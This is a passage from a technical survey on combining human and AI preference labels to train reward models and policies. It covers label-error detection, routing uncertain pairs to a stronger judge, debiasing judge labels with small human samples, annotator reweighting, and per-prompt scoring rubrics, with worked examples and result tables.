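The paper's budgeting example shows how quickly even cheap labels add up. It spends half of its $50,000 on 50,000 human labels and the other half on 500,000 AI labels. This leaves no money for the several million automatically filtered pairs it also includes, at $0.01 each.

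### Finding the labels an AI probably got wrong

Skywork's method needs a set of human labels before it can find errors. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts with AI labels alone. It uses GPT-4o to label every pair, trains a reward model on those labels, and then computes how far the reward model scores GPT-4o's preferred answer above the other one in each pair. A gap of +3 means that the reward model's scores strongly support the label, while a gap of −3 means that it scores the other answer much higher, despite being trained on that label.

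A negative gap suggests that a label may be wrong, because a reward model learns patterns that hold across many pairs. If GPT-4o usually prefers accurate summaries but mislabels one pair, the reward model may learn the preference for accuracy and contradict that label. When the gaps are sorted from highest to lowest, they form a falling curve with two sharp bends. Labels before the first bend, the "elbow", are mostly right, and those after the second, the "knee", are much less reliable. If the elbow is at a gap of +2, the method treats labels with gaps below −2 as mistakes and reverses them automatically, and human labelling starts at −2.

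The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that seem most likely to be correct. It leaves out many of the AI labels near the knee. The process then repeats. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data, or about 9,700 pairs. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the data. The gain on HH-RLHF was 15.9 times the gain from labelling the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

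Choosing the right pairs accounted for only part of the improvement. In a version that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, accuracy was 75.7% after five rounds with no human labels. Adding targeted human labels, without repeating them or removing doubtful AI labels, raised it only to 75.8%. The full method reached 87.7%. A few thousand corrections have little effect if the reward model also trains on many more uncorrected mistakes.

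The saving in human effort is also less certain than it looks, because the experiment used existing labels instead of collecting new ones, and Xu and colleagues had first cleaned them. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed those that contradicted its predictions, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summaries. They argue that this corrected more errors than it introduced, since policies trained on the cleaned labels did better. But the cleaning required the full set of human labels, and it made the "human" answers easier for another reward model to predict. A developer who bought 6% of the labels from real annotators would get noisier ones.

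Consistent bias is also hard to detect with this method. If GPT-4o always prefers longer answers, the reward model will learn to do so too, and the biased labels will have large positive gaps. In RLTHF, people check a sample of these confident labels, but the sample is under 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch only major misunderstandings.

*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reserves part of the human labeling budget for catching confident mistakes. The model answers each problem several times and treats its most common answer as the better one in each pair. People check the pairs with the least consistent answers. They also check some with highly consistent answers, where the problem looks unlike any the model has been shown to get right. The remaining consistent pairs go into training with the model's own labels.

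With CoAct, the accuracy of one of the two base models on grade-school maths rose from 23.5% to 43.6% after four rounds, compared with 34.6% when the pairs to check were chosen at random. But on harder competition maths, the same model did worse in the first round than with random selection (8.5% against 11.4%). CoAct also generates new problems and trains on its own labels, so selection may account for only part of the gain.

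*CoAct* gives a formula for when AI labels help. If N_h is the number of human labels, N_a the number of AI labels and e the AI's error rate, then

shortfall with human labels only / shortfall with both ≥ √(1 + N_a(1 − 2e)² / N_h)

With 1,000 human labels, 10,000 AI labels and an error rate of 25%, the ratio is at least 1.87, so the AI labels cut the shortfall by almost half. At an error rate of 45%, they cut it by only about 5%. The formula assumes random errors. A consistent preference for length violates that assumption and has to be corrected in the training loss.

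### Passing uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

The division of labour can also be reversed. A reward model trained on human labels is fast enough to score every answer during training, while a judge model that reasons before deciding is often more accurate but much slower. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward model for most pairs and passes the uncertain ones to the judge.

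Their reward model compares two answers directly and learned from 6,766 human-labelled pairs. It also estimates how far each new pair lies from its training data:

u = √(1 + λ × variance)

The variance is larger for unfamiliar pairs, and λ sets its weight. If u exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair. This measure targets epistemic uncertainty, so the reward model still judges a familiar pair that splits opinion 60/40, which DeepSeek-R1 would have no better way of settling.

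The developer sets the threshold to trade accuracy against cost. On two benchmarks, the results were:

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Seconds, uncertain / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 / 208 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 / 541 |
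| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 / 1,093 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 / 2,615 |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 |

On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of pairs to the judge gave 86% of the possible improvement in 55% of the time needed to judge every pair. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% gave 69% of the improvement in 53% of the time. Uncertain pairs take the judge longer, so comparing the method with random selection at equal numbers of calls slightly overstates its advantage. Interpolating between the random-selection results to match the time spent reduces the method's lead from 2.5 to about 2.1 points on RewardBench and from 4.8 to about 3.4 on RM-Bench.

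Confident mistakes remain a problem here too. On the hardest RM-Bench pairs, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, the reward model was right 44.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Sending 44.1% of all pairs to the judge raised this to 65.3%, but the judge scored 78.9% when it saw every pair. Many of the remaining errors were on pairs that were not sent to the judge because they looked familiar to the reward model. Xu and colleagues suggest that the same system could send its most uncertain pairs to people, whose labels could improve the reward model.

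### Buying exact labels or comparisons

A developer may also have to choose what kind of human label to buy. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, consider a case in which two AI models each estimate a score. A person can either say which estimate is closer, which is cheap, or find the true score, which is expensive. If a comparison costs 1 and an exact label costs ρ, the budget B limits the purchase:

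ρ × (exact labels) + (comparisons) ≤ B

With a budget of 1,000 and exact labels at 5 each, the developer could buy 200 exact labels, or 100 exact labels and 500 comparisons. An exact label also shows which estimate was closer, so the developer doesn't need a comparison for the same item.

The developer cannot rely on comparisons alone. Suppose the models rate a request's politeness at 6 and 8. If a person says that 8 is closer, the developer learns only that the true score is above 7. Dong and colleagues prove that without a meaningful share of exact labels, the final estimate may never converge on the truth, however many comparisons the developer buys. Comparisons are worth adding if they provide enough information for their price. The method estimates this from a small labelled sample, then varies the chance of buying each kind of label from item to item.

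In a test that estimated how hedging relates to politeness in online requests, the method beat simpler ways of allocating the budget. The comparisons were computed from known politeness scores, so they contained none of the mistakes people make when comparing. The method also estimates a single statistical relationship and does not train a reward model.

The idea still applies to the factual questions a reward model must answer, but not to questions of taste, which have no exact label. For example, to find out whether a disk-repair command is safe, a developer could pay an expert to run it on a test machine or ask someone which of two commands looks safer.

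### Whether better labels lead to better policies

Most of these results measure how well a reward model does on benchmarks, which often disagree with one another. What developers want is a better policy, and pairs that are good for training a reward model may be poor for training a policy. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested this directly. For each prompt, they collected answers from 30 language models, used a selection rule to pick two, and had an AI judge label the pair. They then used each set of pairs to train both a reward model and, through DPO, a policy. The gains below are on a scale from 0 to 1:

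| How the rule picked two answers | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which is better | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Always the same small and large model | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Large predicted difference in quality, with some randomness | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs made little difference to the reward model but cut the policy's gain by about two-thirds. Always pairing responses from the same two models gave the best policy and the worst reward model. Rules that favored large differences in quality did well on both, and with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs they produced better policies than random selection did with 60,000. Melikidze and colleagues argue that clear differences give a less noisy signal than close comparisons between two strong answers. The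 p(1 − p) rule does not account for this because it measures how much information a label gives about one pair's score gap, not how much a policy can learn from that label. The policies were trained with DPO, which does not use a separate reward model, so the experiment does not show that a better reward model can produce a worse policy.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit. The researchers trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, using new answers from each model as it learned. Their rule chose the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. It did not consistently beat random selection and took about 20 times as long per training cycle. One likely reason for the contrast is that all the answers came from a single model and were similar in quality, whereas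 *ActiveUltraFeedback* could choose among 30 models of very different strengths.

Selection did make training more stable for the weakest model. When Gemma 2B trained for harmlessness with random pairs, some runs collapsed, and its average accuracy on general tests fell by 9.6 points with one of the AI judges. With selected pairs, its accuracy barely changed. Oh and colleagues also found that policies trained with a weak judge could win more than 90% of comparisons scored by that judge while losing over 10 points on general tests. They tried only one selection rule. AI judges also supplied all the labels, and the extra computing time might be easier to justify if each label came from a paid expert.

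In the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiments, reward models with higher benchmark scores also produced better policies. Liu and colleagues trained policies against four reward models with benchmark averages of 69.1, 71.2, 77.8 and 85.8. The policies based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.9, 49.0, 50.2 and 52.3 respectively, and those based on Llama 3.1 8B followed the same order. The reward models differed in size, base model and data, so these results do not isolate the value of human labels.

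RLTHF comes closer to doing so. On HH-RLHF, its policy beat the starting model in 58.1% of comparisons, against 52.5% with the same number of human labels on randomly chosen comparisons and 49.2% with AI labels alone. On the Reddit summaries, the figures were 62.3%, 59.8% and 59.2%, so a gain of about nine points in labelling accuracy raised the win rate by three points.

The gains from passing uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 were smaller still. Sending 18.3% of pairs raised the policy's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 28.1% to 29.8%. Sending 6.4% at random lowered it to 26.5%, even though DeepSeek-R1 is more accurate than the reward model, so differences of a point or two may be chance. AI judges also scored the policies in all three of these projects, so it is unclear how much of the improvement people would notice.

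## Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

Adding a few human labels to many AI labels leaves most of the judge's bias in place. If n pairs have human labels and N have AI labels, then

bias after pooling = N / (n + N) × bias of the AI labels

Pooling 200 human labels with 10,000 AI labels leaves 98% of the AI labels' bias, and doubling both sets doesn't change that share. Counting each human label many times would reduce the bias, but the result would then depend mostly on the 200 human labels, and the AI labels would add little.

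### Measuring the gap and subtracting it

To measure the judge's bias and subtract it, the developer needs both kinds of label on the same pairs, so the judge model also labels the pairs that people have labelled. Suppose each pair contains a short and a detailed answer to a technical question, and the developer wants to know how often users prefer the short one. The judge picks the short answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On 200 further pairs, a random sample from the same source, it picks the short answer 72% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. The corrected estimate is

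70% − (72% − 60%) = 58%

Pooling would have given 69.8%. A reward model that learned a single score gap for all these pairs would score the short answer 0.84 higher using the pooled figure and 0.32 higher using the corrected one.

Training a reward model follows the same pattern, with losses in place of percentages:

corrected loss = AI loss on the large set − (AI loss − human loss) on the small set

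On average over possible samples, the two AI losses cancel, leaving the loss that human labels on every pair would have given, however biased the judge is. Xia and colleagues note that the idea comes from survey sampling. Its modern form is called prediction-powered inference.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, apply the correction to image generators and show what it does to individual pairs. Code a choice of the short answer as 1 and of the detailed answer as 0. Pairs without a human label keep the AI label, and pairs with both get the target

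AI label + (n + N)/n × (human label − AI label)

When the human and AI labels for a pair agree, the correction leaves the AI label unchanged. When they disagree, it multiplies the difference between them by 51, given 200 human and 10,000 AI labels. If the AI judge picked the short answer (coded 1) and the person picked the detailed one (coded 0), the target becomes 1 − 51 = −50. If people and the judge disagree on 20% of the 200 pairs, the whole correction comes from those 40 pairs, and one careless human label moves the estimate by half a percentage point.

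### How much precision the AI labels add

The 200 human labels alone would give an estimate of 60% with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points. In the corrected estimate, most of the uncertainty comes from the measured gap. With 20% disagreement, the difference between the two labels has a variance of 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.186, so the standard error is

√(0.186/200 + 0.7 × 0.3/10,000) ≈ 3.1 points

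Ten thousand AI labels have reduced the error by about a tenth. The developer can do better by averaging the corrected estimate with the plain human one. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the weights that minimise the variance, which here are 62% on the corrected estimate and 38% on the human one. The result is 58.8%, with a standard error of 2.8 points, which is about what 300 human labels would achieve on their own. In general, the best weighting multiplies the value of the human labels by at most

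1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between human and AI labels. Here ρ² is 0.34, so the limit is 1.5.

For a single estimate like this one, the AI labels may not be worth buying. At the prices in the Skywork-Reward-V2 budgeting example, having the judge label all 10,200 pairs costs $510, while 100 more human labels cost $50. AI labels are easier to justify when they also train a reward model, which needs examples of many kinds of prompts.

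### What the correction assumes

Subtraction works only if the gap between the judge's labels and human labels is the same on the small set as on the large one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that researchers often build calibration data to study a judge's errors, while test data reflect realistic use. The same problem arises when a developer picks pairs for human labelling because they look difficult, since the judge probably errs more often on them. The developer can fix this by recording each pair's chance of selection and dividing the pair's correction by that chance, but weighting cannot account for kinds of pair that had no chance of selection.

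The judge also must not have learned from the human labels used to correct it. A judge trained on those labels will match them closely, so the measured gap between its labels and the human ones shrinks towards zero while its errors on other pairs remain. When Pham and colleagues had the image generator label pairs using what it had learned from the human labels, the correction added only 0.05 to PickScore, an automatic measure of image preference, compared with 0.20 when they used an outside judge. Judges that see human-labelled examples in their prompts, as in the Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline, raise the same concern, and a developer should correct them with different examples.

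### Debiased preference optimisation

Human and AI pairs often contain answers from different models, because existing human datasets are usually older than the policy in training. A judge may be fair to the old answers and biased about the new ones. Xia and colleagues handle this by weighting each human-labelled pair:

weight = [P_new(answer 1) / P_old(answer 1)] × [P_new(answer 2) / P_old(answer 2)]

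P_new is the probability that the model that wrote the AI-labelled pairs would write the answer, and P_old is the same probability for the model that wrote the human-labelled pairs. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write one answer and three times as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of six. When these probabilities are unknown, a classifier trained to tell the two models' answers apart can estimate the weight.

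Their debiased DPO applies the corrected loss, with these weights, to direct preference optimisation. Under some technical conditions, the policy's shortfall from the best achievable one is at most proportional to

√(v/N) + √(v × ν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights)

Here v measures the complexity of the policies under consideration, and ν is how often the judge and people disagree. Halving the disagreement halves the number of human labels needed to keep the middle term constant, and also reduces the effect of errors in the weights.

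A companion method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. It estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the starting model's, subtracts the judge's measured bias, and generates new answers as training proceeds. Xu, Ye and colleagues had used a similar estimate in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025). Their estimate is doubly robust, meaning that it converges on the truth if either the preference model or the starting model's probabilities are right.

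Xia and colleagues tested their methods with judges that they had deliberately biased. The judge for film reviews favoured the first answer when two were close, the judge for summaries favoured length, and the judge for dialogue favoured text that it found more predictable. The judges matched the trusted labels only 63% to 67% of the time, and one-fifth of the training pairs had trusted labels. Models supplied even the trusted labels: a sentiment classifier for the reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other tasks. The figures below are win rates against the starting model for reviews and against the datasets' own answers for the other tasks:

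| Task | Grader | DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO, all labels trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Sentiment classifier | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries | GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue | GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to a policy trained entirely on trusted labels. The dialogue gains are close to the margin of error, and each figure comes from a single training run. There was also no comparison with a policy trained on the trusted fifth alone, so the results show that correcting AI labels works better than mixing them in uncorrected, but not that adding AI labels helps.

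On summaries, debiased DPO with 10% trusted labels scored 73.4% with Haiku as grader, slightly above the 72.5% for mixed labels with 30% trusted. With GPT-6 Luna as grader, the two were about equal. Reweighting for the different sources of answers added only about half a point, which could be chance. DIPO was less consistent. On summaries, it gained four points with Haiku as grader but lost slightly with GPT-6 Luna. Adding a term based only on trusted labels raised DIPO's Haiku score from 69.8% to 75.8%, but that term also halves the effective drift penalty, so some of the gain may come from letting the policy drift further.

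The image experiments by Pham and colleagues include real human labels and the missing comparison. They used 5,000 pairs of images, of which 1,250 kept their human labels and a judge model labelled the rest, matching people 83% of the time. On the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, the PickScore results were:

| Training labels | PickScore |
|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, mixed | 22.61 |
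| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 22.84 |

On another dataset, where the judge matched people 93% of the time, the correction gained only 0.03 over mixing because there was less bias to remove. In blind comparisons of the images, excluding ties, people preferred the corrected model to the mixed one 54.1% of the time, and the model trained on all the human labels to the corrected one 54.0% of the time. So the automatic score probably overstates how close the corrected model came to the one trained on all the human labels.

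The correction can also make results worse. When Pham and colleagues randomised the AI labels until they were right half the time, the corrected version of an older generator scored 21.65, below the 21.76 it reached with the 1,250 human labels alone. At full strength, the correction adds the AI judge's noise even if the judge's labels carry no information.

### Accepting some bias to reduce the total error

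The best weighting in the short-answer example had a standard error of 2.83 points. Unlimited AI labels would only reduce it to 2.82, because the estimate of the judge's bias would still depend on 200 human labels. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that unbiased corrections of this kind have a similar error floor when developers use them to train models.

Each training step changes the model's parameters in a direction, called the gradient, that the software estimates from a batch of labels. With n human labels in the batch, the variance of an unbiased estimate cannot fall below S/n, where

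S = σ² − C²/σ_f²

In this formula, σ² measures how much the gradient from a human label varies between pairs, σ_f² measures the same variation for AI labels, and C, the covariance, measures how much the two gradients vary together. S is therefore the part of the variation in human-label gradients that the AI labels cannot predict, and adding more AI labels does not change it.

ABC-Align (the letters stand for "adaptive bias control") gets below this floor by applying only a fraction, a, of the correction. When a is 1 the estimate is unbiased, and when a is 0 it relies on the AI labels. In between, it keeps a bias of (1 − a) × B, where B is the size of the difference between the average gradient from AI labels and the average gradient from human labels. If AI labels are plentiful, the total squared error is smallest at

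a* = B² / (B² + S/n)

and that smallest error is a* × S/n. A large bias pushes a* towards 1, and so does a large n, because more human labels make the correction more reliable. A small bias or a small n pushes it towards 0.

For the short-answer estimate, B is 0.12 and S/n is 0.00079, so the formula gives an a* of 0.95. Accepting a little bias then cuts the typical error only from 2.8 to 2.7 points. The method helps most when the judge's bias is already small. If the bias were 2 points and S/n stayed the same, a* would be about one-third and the typical error would fall to 1.6 points.

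B is unknown, and the measured gap in the example has a standard error of about 3 points, so a developer could not tell a 2-point bias from none. Squaring a noisy gap also overstates the bias on average. One version of ABC-Align avoids this by splitting the human labels in half, measuring the gap in each half and multiplying the two results. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they average out. For reward models and DPO, the method adjusts both a and the weight on the extra AI labels after each training step.

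Frankel and colleagues compared ABC-Align with an unbiased correction that also tunes its own weight. They trained a reward model's output layer on Skywork preference data, and all the parameters of a 3-billion-parameter policy with DPO on UltraFeedback. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs, where "trusted" labels are the dataset's own:

| Training and source of AI labels | Share trusted | Trusted only | Mixed | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
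|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 20% of labels flipped | 1% | 64% | – | 70% | 77% |
| Reward model, judge agreeing 82% | 5% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Reward model, judge agreeing 74% | 5% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| Reward model, judge agreeing 66% | 5% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Reward model, judge agreeing 50% | 5% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |
| DPO, 10% of labels flipped | 5% | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
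| DPO, 10% of labels flipped | 30% | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

With DPO, ABC-Align did better with 5% trusted labels than training on trusted labels alone did with 30%. In reinforcement learning on school maths problems, trusted scores recorded whether an answer was correct, and a noisy reward model scored the problems that had no trusted score. ABC-Align reached 72.1% accuracy with trusted scores for 5% of the problems and 75.2% with 30%, about 1.5 to 2 points above the unbiased correction.

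Random flips are an easy test for a method that tolerates bias. They shrink the score gap between two answers, but the better answer is still labeled as better most of the time, whereas a preference for length can reverse the order. The rows with real judges are more informative and more surprising. A judge that agrees with people half the time gives no information overall about which answer they prefer, yet ABC-Align gained five points from using it. Part of the advantage may therefore come from steadier training rather than the content of the AI labels.

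Frankel and colleagues also fixed the weights in advance to test directly whether accepting bias helps. With 5% trusted labels and 10% of the others flipped, the best biased mixture reached about 69%, the best unbiased one about 67%, and ABC-Align's automatic rule about 68%. All three are well below the 77% in the table's first row, which had fewer trusted labels and more flips, so the experiments must have differed in other ways. The direct test suggests that accepting bias adds a point or two, much less than the seven points in that row.

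### The factor-of-two limit

Judge models are especially attractive for evaluating new models that few people can grade, but Dorner and colleagues prove that unbiased correction helps little in this case. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. Then ρ² cannot exceed 1/2 and 1/(1 − ρ²) cannot exceed 2, so correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed, even with unlimited AI labels.

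For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades 90% of the model's answers correctly. Even if the judge caught every wrong answer, it would also reject an equal number of right ones, because it makes as many mistakes as the model. In that case ρ² is 0.44, and 100 human labels combined with the judge's labels give an estimate as precise as 180 human labels alone. High agreement does not guarantee even this gain. A judge that approved 90% of the answers at random would be right 82% of the time and have no average bias, but its verdicts would not make the estimate more precise.

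In tests on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and on MT-Bench, the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Dorner and colleagues add that earlier studies rarely found gains above 50%. The theorem doesn't cover the short-answer example, because the judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs and short answers win only 60%. Even so, the gain there is only a factor of 1.5.

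The limit loosens if judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could cut the need for human labels by up to a factor of four. Judges have become much better at spotting errors, but the models they judge have improved too, and the limit depends on how the two compare. The proof covers only unbiased methods of estimating a model's average score. ABC-Align can do better than the limit when the judge's bias is small, because it does not require removing all of that bias.

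### When the human labels come from the wrong people

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth, so they move the AI labels towards the preferences of whoever supplied the human ones. Suppose the 200 labels come from IT support workers, who choose the short answer only 30% of the time. The measured gap becomes 72 − 30 = 42 points, and the corrected estimate is 70 − 42 = 28%. But 60% of users want the short answer, so the judge's original estimate of 70% was much closer.

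If the sample contains some people from every relevant group, the developer can reweight it to match the users. Suppose 160 of the 200 annotators work in IT support and 40 do not, while only 20% of users do. Each IT worker's label then gets a weight of 0.25, and each of the other labels gets a weight of 4. If 30% of the IT workers and 67.5% of the others choose the short answer, the weighted figure is 60%, compared with 37.5% before weighting. The weighted figure is less precise because most of the weight falls on 40 people. The 200 labels give only about as much precision as 62 labels from a representative sample.

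Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine reweighting with AI predictions. They prompt a language model to rate answers as a person of a given age, education or background would, and use these "persona" ratings to help predict how real people would rate. The estimate is

average predicted rating among users + average of weight × (actual − predicted rating) among annotators

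The method is reliable if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. The weights can also account for annotators who skip some questions, for example because the content is upsetting. In simulations based partly on two real datasets, standard prediction-powered methods gave confidence intervals that missed the true average when the sample was skewed, while this method's intervals remained reliable under stronger skew.

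Guerdan and colleagues still have to assume that annotators and users with the same recorded characteristics would rate an answer alike on average. If the data record age but how much detail people prefer depends on technical skill, the weights will not correct for differences in skill between the two groups.

### When one correction hides opposite errors

A representative sample fixes the average but can still leave large errors for particular users. Suppose half the users are novices, who choose the short answer 84% of the time, and half are experts, who choose it 36% of the time. Together they choose it 60% of the time, as before. The judge does not know who is asking, and picks the short answer equally often for both groups. On the large set, the single 12-point correction then has these effects:

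| Group | People's choice | Judge before correction | Judge after correction | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 84% | 70% | 58% | −14 points | −26 points |
| Experts | 36% | 70% | 58% | +34 points | +22 points |

The correction nearly doubles the error for novices. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a stricter test called multicalibration, which requires the judge's stated probabilities to match how often people choose each answer, within every group and at every level of confidence. Its groups represent known judge biases, but a developer could define them by type of user. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) models how often a judge wrongly accepts or rejects an answer, and allows those rates to differ between parts of the data.

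Correcting each group separately requires more human labels. If 200 labels are split evenly between two groups, the standard error of each group's correction is roughly 1.4 times as large as that of a single correction based on all 200. If they are split among twenty groups, with ten labels each, the standard error is about 14 points, larger than the 12-point bias the developer set out to remove. The developer must also know which group each annotator and user belongs to, which a dataset that records only the winning answer does not show.

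## Scoring criteria that change with the task

The criteria for a good answer depend on the prompt. They can include whether a recommended drug dose is safe or whether a poem states its theme too plainly. Correcting a judge's average error does not supply these criteria, so developers write a rubric for each prompt, train the reward model to write its own principles, or keep several reward functions and choose or weight them to suit the task.

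### A rubric for each prompt

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models in medicine and science, where no program can check many of the answers. A judge model marks each criterion in the prompt's rubric as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here c is the judge's mark and w is the criterion's weight, which was 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. "Pitfall" criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding a likely mistake, had a weight of 0.9.

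Language models wrote the rubrics for about 40,000 prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. They based each rubric on a reference answer. Human expertise entered only through these answers, and stronger language models had written some of the answers.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged them. Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer only with the others in its group:

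advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Because of this, it does not matter if one prompt's rubric is harsher than another's. But a criterion that all or none of the 16 answers meet has no effect on which answers training favours.

The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. In the best rubric method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall grade instead of adding up the weights. This method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's 1–10 grades without a rubric. It also gained 7% on a set of multiple-choice science questions. A generic rubric for every prompt did worse. The importance labels did not seem to help, since removing them raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

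### A medical answer and a poem

One prompt in the medical dataset describes a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Slightly shortened, the rubric is:

| Criterion | Weight |
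|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation, then the safer dose | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 |
| Says the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 |
| Avoids giving the full dose with no mention of the risk | 0.9 |

Suppose another prompt asks for a short poem about a dead grandmother's kitchen. Its rubric gives 3 points for a concrete image of the room, 3 for conveying loss without naming it, 2 for staying within twelve lines and 2 for avoiding stock phrases. Take a short medical answer that meets all its criteria and a poem that meets all of its own except the one about stock phrases:

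| Text | Medical rubric | Poem rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answer | 100% | 40% |
| Poem | 17% | 80% |

The medical answer gets 4 of the 10 points on the poem rubric for being short and avoiding stock phrases. The poem gets 0.9 of the 5.3 points on the medical rubric for not recommending the full dose. Irrelevant text can meet criteria about what to avoid, so a rubric also needs criteria that check whether the answer does what the prompt asked.

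Even the right rubric can score a dangerous answer above a safe one if the judge is lenient. Suppose one answer uses the formula and the patient's values correctly, says the acidosis is severe, and recommends all 780 mEq. A strict judge would give it 32% and give 49% to a one-line answer that recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk of giving more. But the dangerous answer also partly meets two other criteria, because it shows the calculation but not the safer dose, and mentions severity but doesn't urge caution. A lenient judge that credits both would give it 51%.

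### Human-written and AI-written rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different rewards and tested them on another 1,000:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's 1–10 grade, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's 1–10 grade, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
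| AI-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The AI-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' when the model that wrote them was given a good answer. In a related comparison without reference answers, rubrics written by GPT-4o reached 34.2%, so the choice of model also matters.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, found a much larger gap when they tested whether judges could pick the better of two answers. For each of 1,147 pairs, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria from the prompt alone, and a senior reviewer combined them. Each judge then chose an answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human one:

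| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The AI-written rubrics often missed important criteria. Across five methods of generating them, they included between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the AI-written criteria matched no human one. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, but the AI-written rubric checked the arithmetic and so favoured an answer that assumed 3%. Sampling more rubrics from the same model did not help, whereas using eight human criteria instead of two raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 75.4% to 85.3%.

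The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that were likely to mislead a judge, such as those whose worse answer was longer or sounded more confident. This is why some judges scored below 50% without a rubric. The models also had no reference answers to work from. Showing a model similar human-written rubrics may not make its own rubrics good enough to replace human ones. In *RubricRAG* (2026), doing so made the model's rubrics closer to physicians' in wording but not in meaning.

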